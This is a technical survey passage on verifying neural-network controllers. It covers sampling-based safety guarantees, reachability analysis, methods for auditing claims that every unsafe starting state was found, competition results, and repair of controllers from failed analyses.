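An exact counter confirmed this for 252 boxes labelled safe for one small network. It found violations in two of them, making up 0.031% of one box and 0.049% of the other. (The paper's supplement compares these shares with a limit of 0.05%, but the setting it used allows 0.5%.) Together they make up only about five billionths of the input region, but they show that the boxes not labelled safe do not contain every violating input. When 0.031% of a box is violating, 3,500 samples all miss the violations about one time in three.

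A tolerance of 0.5% is also large when violations are rare. On one of the aircraft networks, about 0.3% of the inputs violate the requirement, and ε-ProVe labelled 99.24% of the region safe. The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of that safe area to be unsafe, so it alone does not rule out that the safe boxes contain every violation. An analyst who wants to find most of the unsafe inputs must set the tolerance well below the fraction of inputs that are unsafe. At a tolerance of 0.01%, each box needs about 161,000 samples.

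The stated confidence level of 99.9% needs a small correction. The theorem adjusts the sample size for the number of boxes returned, but any test can wrongly accept a box that is too unsafe, including tests of boxes that are usually split. Marzari and colleagues allowed up to 18 successive splits, which could mean as many as 524,287 tests. In that worst case, the confidence is still at least 98.7%.

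The coverage guarantee is that the safe boxes contain most of the truly safe inputs, provided these form large enough blocks. It also requires the smallest permitted box to be larger than the tolerated share, here 0.5% of the input region. Otherwise the samples might all miss a small safe block inside a box labelled unsafe. The experiments do not meet this condition, because even the 335 boxes of the small test network have an average size of 0.23%. The good coverage in the experiments is therefore an empirical result, not a guaranteed one.

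### Fewer and larger boxes

ε-ProVe can produce thousands of fragments. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reduce their number with RF-ProVe, which learns the boxes from data. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the input region into boxes, and the method keeps those in which every training sample has the wanted output. It then draws fresh samples from each candidate and discards the box if even one fails.

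The next table compares it, on number of regions and running time, with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, whose polytopes are proven correct.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 15 (12.8 s) | 122 (0.65 s) | 15 (0.3 s) |
| Balancing a pole | 66 (32 s) | 72 (2 s) | 22 (4.5 s) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 (85 s) | 440 (12 s) | 42 (59 s) |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 1,002 (656 s) | 4,929 (260 s) | 136 (66 s) |

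The target was to cover 90% of the wanted inputs in the collision-avoidance and rejoining tasks, and 75% in the others. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on the rejoining task. PREMAP stopped at 78.7%, and ε-ProVe stopped at 85.0% because of memory problems. Between 0.06% and 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes lay outside the wanted set. Without the test on fresh samples, this error rose to about 3.5% on the landing and rejoining tasks, so boxes that contain only wanted training samples often include unwanted inputs too.

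The guarantee is somewhat weaker than the stated 99.9%. The published algorithm uses the sample size for a single box, 1,379, however many boxes it tests. For the 136 boxes of the rejoining task, the individual risks of 0.1% add up to 13.6%. The algorithm also skips the fresh test for boxes that already contain enough training samples, even though those same samples were used to set the boxes' edges.

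### Sampling as a guide for a proof

Sampling can also be used to choose the regions that a sound method then checks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a safe output, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution. The method samples points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs and fits a decision tree to them, which splits the input region into boxes, called *probabilistic hulls*. The verifier CROWN then tries to prove each box wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound.

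Neither bound needs a confidence level, because a bad sample only leads to a poor split. The region analysed holds more than 99.999% of the probability. The unsafe and undecided boxes together contain every violating input in that region, provided the analyst also keeps the very small boxes that the method stops splitting.

For one aircraft network, Li and colleagues' method put the safe probability between 98.47% and 100% in 47 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool based on star sets, took 316 seconds and gave a wider range, from 93.37% to 99.72%. But ProbStar's upper bound means that at least 0.28% of the probability is unsafe, while the new method confirmed no unsafe inputs. On the other eight networks tested, the new method also gave narrower ranges by proving more inputs safe, and ProbStar always confirmed at least as much unsafe probability. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs,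 the undecided share was still between 8% and 65%, depending on the network and the requirement.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled regions to train a safety certificate, a second neural network that marks out a set of states. The certificate is valid if every state in the set is safe and the closed loop never leaves the set. The system then stays safe for unlimited time from any start in the set. During training, a method based on RF-ProVe looks for regions where these conditions fail. The training procedure draws states from those regions, checks each one exactly and uses the real violations to correct the certificate. When it finds no more violations, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming checks the conditions over the whole state space.

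An error in the sampled regions therefore adds time but cannot cause a false certificate to be accepted. The comparison method finds violations one at a time by following gradients.

| System | Safe starts certified, single violations | Safe starts certified, sampled regions | Time, single violations | Time, sampled regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
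| Pole on a cart | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |
| Model racing car | none within 150 min | 61.6% | none within 150 min | 1,729 s |

Certified starts did not increase for the cart, probably because boxes fit its curved boundaries badly. For the robot arm, the last formal check took 70 seconds, compared with 47 for the older method. When uniform random sampling replaced the regions, training produced no certificate for the arm within 5,000 rounds.

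The starting states that a valid certificate does not prove safe form an outer approximation of the unsafe starting states. For the cart, this approximation is loose and includes more than half of the safe starting states. The proof also applies only to a neural-network model of the closed loop.

### From one pass to a closed loop

Methods that only run the network on samples can treat a whole closed loop as one function. Let m(x) be the distance from a state x to the unsafe set, with a negative value if x lies inside it. Then define

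F(x₀) = the smallest value of m(gᵗ(x₀)) for t from 1 to T.

A starting state is unsafe if F is negative. Each sample is now a simulation of up to T steps, and ε-ProVe can split the initial set by the sign of F just as it splits a network's inputs. The required number of samples stays the same, but a longer horizon can break the unsafe starting states into smaller, more scattered pockets, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' formula contains e^(LT). Methods that rely on CROWN are harder to extend to this setting because they must bound every step, and the errors in those bounds accumulate.

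Sampling each step separately is riskier. If the estimated reachable set at each step misses 0.1% of the states, up to 5% of trajectories may leave the estimates at some point over 50 steps. This bound holds only if the samples at each step follow the distribution of states that the loop reaches. In the earlier variant of the running example, where the next state equals the control input, half of all starts lead exactly to zero. The next states fill [−2, 0], and uniform samples from that interval will almost never include zero. Coverage has to be counted over starting states because such samples would almost certainly miss a failure at zero, even though it would affect half the starts.

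Sampling guarantees can also miss unsafe starts when the system has disturbances. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) treats the loop as a function of the start and the disturbance and draws both at random, so its guarantee applies to pairs of starts and disturbances, not to starts alone. If every start crashes under one disturbance in 2,000, only 0.05% of the pairs are unsafe, yet every start belongs to the may set because at least one disturbance makes it crash.

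Many statistical methods estimate the reachable set rather than the unsafe starting states. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares three of them by their *violation probability*, the chance that a new trajectory ends outside the estimated set. Scenario optimisation fits the smallest set that contains the samples, conformal prediction uses a separate calibration sample to choose the set's size, and the holdout method tests a finished estimate on fresh samples. If the estimated set does not overlap the unsafe set, the share of starting states that lead to the unsafe set is at most the violation probability. If the two sets overlap, the estimate does not show which starting states lead there.

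In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to set a battery's charging current every 15 seconds. The battery must reach 90% charge within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C. They simulated 320 steps from each of 100,000 random starting states, which differed in voltage, temperature, age and manufacturing quality. At each step they recorded only a label showing which of 20 charge bands the battery was in and whether its voltage and temperature were within their limits.

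They built an *abstraction* from these records, a finite model whose states are sequences of six successive labels. One sequence can lead to another if its last five labels match the other's first five. The abstraction contains every recorded run and new combinations of their parts. Some of the abstraction's paths for the first controller broke the requirement.

Such a path begins with six labels, which a great many different batteries could produce. Finding all of those batteries would require inverting the simulation, which Coppola and colleagues say is generally impossible. They instead selected the ones among the 100,000 simulated starts whose labels matched. This gives a list of real starting conditions. The new combinations may have flagged some safe ones, but the recorded runs show which ones actually fail. The list omits any unsafe starts that lie between the samples.

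The matching starts were spread fairly evenly, so the researchers divided the initial voltages and temperatures into eight cells and trained a separate network for each. The new abstraction had 166 sequences, and all its paths met the requirement. With 99.9999% confidence, the probability that a new random start produces behavior outside the abstraction is below 0.0444%, or about one in 2,250.

The basic bound is tighter on the same data. All 100,000 runs met the requirement, so at the same confidence the share of failing starts is below 0.0138%. The abstraction, however, can be reused for other requirements. Coppola and colleagues used it to show, without new simulations, that the battery reaches 50% charge within 33.75 minutes, with the same probability and confidence as before.

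## Checking a claim that all unsafe starts were found

Users of any of these methods may claim that the result contains every unsafe start. An auditor can test this claim without repeating the whole analysis, starting with the claim's wording and ending with the differences between the model and the real system.

### State the claim in full

A full claim specifies the plant, the controller, the initial set, the unsafe set, the horizon and the permitted disturbances. It also specifies whether the analysis found one unsafe start, a region containing all unsafe starts, or the exact set of them. If the system has disturbances, the claim should cover every start from which some permitted disturbance leads to the unsafe set within the horizon (the may set).

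Published results need careful reading on these points. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their reachability tools on shared closed-loop benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark, a double pendulum, has a "more robust" and a "less robust" controller. The more robust controller fails and the less robust one passes, but they have different requirements. The more robust controller must keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, while the less robust one must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for one second.

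The size of the initial set can differ too. The tool CORA verified a pole-balancing benchmark, but only after its developers reduced every side of the initial set to 40% of its length. With four state variables, this leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

### Replay the flagged starts

The auditor next simulates flagged starts on the original system, without the rounding or relaxation used in the analysis. Without disturbances, one run shows whether a start is unsafe or a false alarm. With disturbances, a safe run shows only that the start is safe under the disturbances simulated, so the auditor should also search for worse ones. Bak and Tran used such simulations to confirm the aircraft collisions their analysis found.

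Simulations have numerical errors, so when CORA finds a failing simulation, it repeats the run as a reachability analysis from the same starting state to enclose the true trajectory. The tool JuliaReach does the same.

Replaying a random sample of flagged starts gives an estimate of how many are truly unsafe. It can't reveal unsafe starts that the analysis missed, because those lie outside the flagged region.

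### Sample the region declared safe

One confirmed failure from a starting state in the region declared safe refutes the claim. If the auditor finds none, the test gives only a statistical limit on the share of that region that is unsafe, as described in the previous section.

Random samples should be only part of this check. The edge of the flagged region and the corners of the initial set are also good places to look. In the ARCH-COMP double-pendulum benchmark, the tool CROWN-Reach found a failure at the corner where all four variables are at their maximum. A uniform random sample has only a one in 10,000 chance of falling in the top tenth of all four ranges.

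The braking car with generated camera images shows that random sampling can miss failures. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) ran 5,000 simulations in each of the system's 10,000 cells and found failures in 3,463. In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* added a targeted search to the random samples and reported failures in 3,464 cells of the same system.

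Cai and colleagues had left the extra cell undecided, so they made no false claim about it. But an analyst who assumed that every cell without a failing simulation was safe would have been wrong about that cell, despite 50 million simulations in total.

### Compare with an exact run on a smaller problem

An exact analysis of the whole problem may take too long, but the auditor can run one on a small part of the initial set or over a shorter horizon. Neither change can add unsafe starts, so any unsafe start this analysis finds is also unsafe in the full problem. If the claimed set omits one, the claim is false.

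The rounded version of the running example fails this test. For unsafe set B, it flagged the positive starts from 0.5 to 0.8. An exact run on the starts from 0.75 to 0.85 shows all of them are unsafe, so the rounded analysis missed those above 0.8. The auditor should choose test pieces along the edge of the claimed set, where errors are most likely.

An exact run on a smaller initial set, with the original horizon and neural network, also identifies false alarms within that set. A run with a shorter horizon can't, because a flagged start may still become unsafe after the run ends. A run with a smaller neural network may expose a bug in the software, but a mismatch would not directly refute the claim about the original controller.

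Verifying a small part of the initial set does not verify the rest. JuliaReach could not verify a quadrotor benchmark on the full initial set, but it succeeded on a smaller set that was one hundredth as wide in each of six variables and so had a trillionth of the volume.

### Tighten the settings

The auditor can also repeat the analysis with smaller cells, fewer relaxed neurons or more time steps treated together. Every valid inner approximation must lie inside every valid outer approximation, whatever settings produced them. If any inner approximation extends outside an outer one, at least one run contains an error.

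Large changes between runs show that much of the undecided region comes from the analysis settings. In the braking study, Cai and colleagues proved no cells safe when they analysed one time step at a time, 384 when they combined two steps, and 2,669 when they combined three. The 2026 study combined forward and backward analysis with splitting and proved all but one of the 3,868 remaining undecided cells safe, which shrank the outer approximation of the unsafe starts from 7,331 cells to 3,464. This took about 1,030 hours of computation on graphics processors.

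A more familiar tool can also succeed with more splitting. In the 2024 competition, CORA returned "unknown" after 8 seconds on a robot-navigation benchmark. In 2026, it verified the same benchmark in 412 seconds by splitting the initial set repeatedly.

A set that stops changing is not necessarily exact, because a fixed error band can leave starts undecided at any cell width.

Changing some settings changes the system being checked. Cai and colleagues also reduced the braking controller's rate from 20 decisions a second to 10 and then 5. The undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4% and then 3.5%, because the analysis had fewer steps over which to accumulate errors. But the number of cells with failures rose by 1.7% and 4.4%, because the slower controllers performed worse. A proof for the controller that makes 5 decisions a second does not apply to the one that makes 20. ArjomandBigdeli and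 colleagues note more generally that frequent control usually improves performance but makes verification harder.

### The ratio of inner to outer volume

If an analysis gives both an inner and an outer approximation, the auditor can divide their volumes:

q = volume of the inner approximation / volume of the outer approximation.

The true unsafe start set S lies between the two, so its volume does too. Its exact volume is unknown, but it cancels out of the following product:

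(volume of S / outer volume) × (inner volume / volume of S) = q.

The first factor is the share of flagged starts that are unsafe. The second is the share of unsafe starts that the analysis has already proved unsafe. Neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least q.

For unsafe set B in the running example, cells of width 1/16 gave an inner length of 0.5 and an outer length of 0.625, a ratio of 80%. The auditor can therefore guarantee, without knowing the true set, that at least 80% of the flagged length is unsafe and that the analysis has proved at least 80% of the unsafe length to be unsafe. The true length is 0.6, so 96% of the flagged length is actually unsafe (0.6/0.625), and the analysis has proved 83% of the unsafe length to be unsafe (0.5/0.6). Halving the cell width raises the ratio to 90%.

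A low ratio means that the analysis has not shown which flagged starts are unsafe. The flagged starts may still include every unsafe one. The guarantee holds only if both approximations are proven and use the same unsafe set, horizon and disturbances.

The 2026 analysis in the braking study found either a proof of safety or a failing simulation for each of the 10,000 cells. The 3,464 cells with a failing simulation cover 34.6% of the initial set, but they may also contain safe starts, so they form only an outer approximation of the unsafe set. The failing starts alone have no area, so the ratio is zero.

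Simple mechanics gives a better inner approximation. In the study's model, the car can decelerate by at most 7.93 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. Every start closer to the obstacle than this leads to a collision, whatever the neural network does. These starts cover 31.5% of the initial set, which spans speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 60 metres. The ratio is then 31.5/34.6, or 91%.

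### Where the model and the real system differ

Even a perfect analysis finds only the starts that are unsafe in the model. The auditor must therefore check how the model differs from the real system, and whether each difference could make the analysis miss unsafe starts or only cause false alarms.

Checks at separate time steps, such as those by Akinwande and colleagues and by Bak and Tran, can miss a collision between two steps. The set of unsafe starts can also change with the controller's timing, even if the network and the physical system stay the same. In an ARCH-COMP benchmark, a pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools verified this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a start from which the pendulum is still outside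 the permitted range after half a second. Sasaki and colleagues also mention attitude control as a benchmark where this assumption can change the outcome, but they report immrax's result as a violation in their table and as verified in their text, so an auditor would need to rerun it.

Many analyses also replace continuous motion with *forward Euler* steps, which assume that the speed stays constant until the next step. For a car that brakes fully from 30 metres per second, steps of 0.05 seconds make the calculated stopping distance about 0.75 metres too long, which can cause false alarms. For an accelerating car, the calculated distance would be too short, which could hide a collision. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) bounds both the Euler error and the error of a learned plant model, then tightens its safety conditions by these bounds.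 A proof for the model then also holds for the real motion, provided that the assumptions behind the bounds hold.

**Floating-point arithmetic.** Bak and Tran point out that rounding errors can make a network verifier unsound. The 2026 braking study computes its bounds with 32-bit numbers and makes the final comparisons with 64-bit numbers. It also repeats failing simulations at higher precision, but it does not claim that its proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. An auditor can require a safety margin, for example by accepting a proof only if the car stops at least a centimetre before the obstacle. The margin must be larger than the possible rounding error, so the auditor also needs a bound on that error.

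An analysis with a two-minute time horizon would have missed Bak and Tran's collision at 159 seconds. ARCH-COMP's vertical collision-avoidance benchmark begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, but it checks their altitude difference only for the first 10 seconds. Passing the benchmark therefore does not show that the aircraft avoid each other when they meet.

In the braking study, by contrast, the 11.9-second horizon does not cause the analysis to miss any unsafe starts. The modelled car slows by at least 2.53 metres per second every second even without braking, so it stops within that time from any permitted speed.

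No formula describes every image that a camera might produce from a given position, so the braking and taxiing studies use image generators, an approach called *surrogate verification*. Cai and colleagues use a generator that takes the distance to the obstacle and four random numbers as input. They acknowledge that a proof for the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The four random numbers have no clear physical meaning, so it's hard to tell which conditions the proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces them with physical quantities. In its colour version of the braking system, the only replacement is the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The new generator has about 29,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 3.86 million for an earlier one. On a scale where 1 means identical image structure,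 the new generator scored 0.823 on images not used in training, and the earlier one scored 0.489.

With this model, the analysis lets the sun's height change at every time step, which adds impossible trajectories and may cause false alarms. It also cannot cover rain or a dirty lens, so it may miss starts that are unsafe only under those conditions. The training and test images come from a driving simulator, and no proof relates the generated images to those from a real camera.

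The main colour experiment also uses a different controller from the released one. The original estimates the distance with an attention network, which is difficult to analyse, so the experiment uses a convolutional network instead. The procedure proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, almost all because it had not analysed them yet. These results may not hold for the original controller.

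An auditor can test the image generator by repeating the replays and the sampling with the driving simulator's own images, or with a real camera on a test track. The study cites work in which failures found in a generated world also occurred on a real robot system. That supports using generated worlds to find failures, but it does not show that they reveal every failure.

### What tool competitions test

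ARCH-COMP records whether a tool verified a requirement, showed that it fails, or reached no conclusion. Sasaki and colleagues explain that JuliaReach can show that a requirement fails by analysing part of the initial set and stopping at the first violation.

JuliaReach's developers start with every state variable at its highest initial value. From that state, the more robust double-pendulum controller fails within 18 control periods, and an airplane controller fails within seven. Finding the pendulum failure took 0.4 seconds. Verifying the less robust pendulum controller took 825 seconds, because the tool had to cover the entire initial set, which it split into 72 boxes.

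CORA and CROWN-Reach also look for failing simulations. This is an efficient way to answer the competition's question, but it doesn't test whether a tool can find all unsafe starts, because a tool that found every one would get the same result as a tool that found a single unsafe corner point.

The 2024 competition followed the same practice. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) mentions that NNV, one of the participating tools, can find every counterexample input of a network on its own, but the competition did not require that set.

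A competition could test completeness for the set by asking each tool for an inner and an outer approximation. The organisers could then check whether the outer approximation contains every start in a hidden collection of known unsafe starts, and compare tools by the ratio q. They would disqualify any result that missed even one of these starts, however high its ratio.

### Which errors matter for which use

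A claim may be strong enough for one purpose but not another. The table shows what happens if the analysis misses an unsafe start or raises a false alarm.

| Use of the result | Effect of a missed unsafe start | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting where the system may start | The operator permits a start that leads to failure | The operator forbids a safe start |
| Switching to a backup controller | The backup stays off when the system needs it | The system switches unnecessarily |
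| Repairing the controller | A fault remains | The repair changes behaviour that already worked |
| Debugging | Little harm if the analysis finds another example of the same fault | Engineers look for a fault that does not exist |

The first two uses therefore need a valid outer approximation, debugging needs only an inner one, and repair benefits from both.

An analyst can prove that a new controller has a smaller volume of unsafe starts than an old one by showing that the new controller's outer approximation has a smaller volume than the old controller's inner approximation. Comparing the two outer approximations is not enough, because one may be smaller only because its controller is easier to analyse.

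A designer also needs to know which failures a new controller could prevent. In the grayscale braking study, even full braking is too late for starts in at least 91% of the flagged area. Retraining the network can't make those starts safe, so the designer would have to improve the brakes or keep the car out of those states.

### Repairing a controller from a failed analysis

In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues presented ReachECO, a method that uses a failed reachability analysis to repair the controller. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one constant action in each. The repair proceeds as follows:

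1. ReachECO computes boxes that enclose the reachable states, one step at a time, until a box might lead to the unsafe set or to the losing set, from which failure is unavoidable.
2. It searches for other actions that would keep every trajectory from that box safe.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. It combines the changes. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a set of actions that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.
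5. It resumes the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The method uses an outer approximation of the reachable states, so it does not overlook a possible failure. It uses an inner approximation of the losing set. It therefore rules out an action because of the losing set only if the action might lead to a state that is certainly lost.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe in the model, and that the procedure always ends under their assumptions. They also prove a form of completeness. If some controller with the same cells and available actions would pass ReachECO's own safety analysis, ReachECO will find a controller that passes, provided it tries every action.

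This completeness is relative to the abstraction, meaning the boxes and other approximations used in the analysis. A safe controller may fail the analysis because the boxes are too large, so a safe repair may still exist when ReachECO returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues also describe trying every action as largely aspirational, because there may be too many. Their theorem is about finding a repair and doesn't guarantee a list of all the original controller's unsafe starts.

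In Kresse and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the reachability analysis found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed the controller's action in 39 cells, and the new controller passed the analysis. The simulations almost never visited several of the changed regions. Kresse and colleagues say that these regions may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or false alarms from the analysis. The new controller is certified either way, but the changed cells are not evidence that the original controller had unsafe starts there.

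In a cruise-control experiment, ReachECO repaired all five controllers tested and certified them for unlimited time. Repair was much faster when more of the losing set was known. For initial distances up to 30 metres, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds with none of the losing set known, 29 seconds when ReachECO computed part of it during the run, and 3 seconds when the whole set was available from the start. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained neural-network controllers for another 200,000 steps with a reward for safe behaviour. None of these controllers was safe in every test simulation.

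In a spacecraft-docking task, repairing the worst of three controllers changed the actions in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The other cells keep their original actions, but a trajectory that starts in one of them can still change if it passes through a repaired cell. An auditor therefore has to recheck trajectories from the whole initial set, including those that were safe before the repair. The claim is now that no unsafe starts remain, so one confirmed failure from anywhere in the initial set would refute it.
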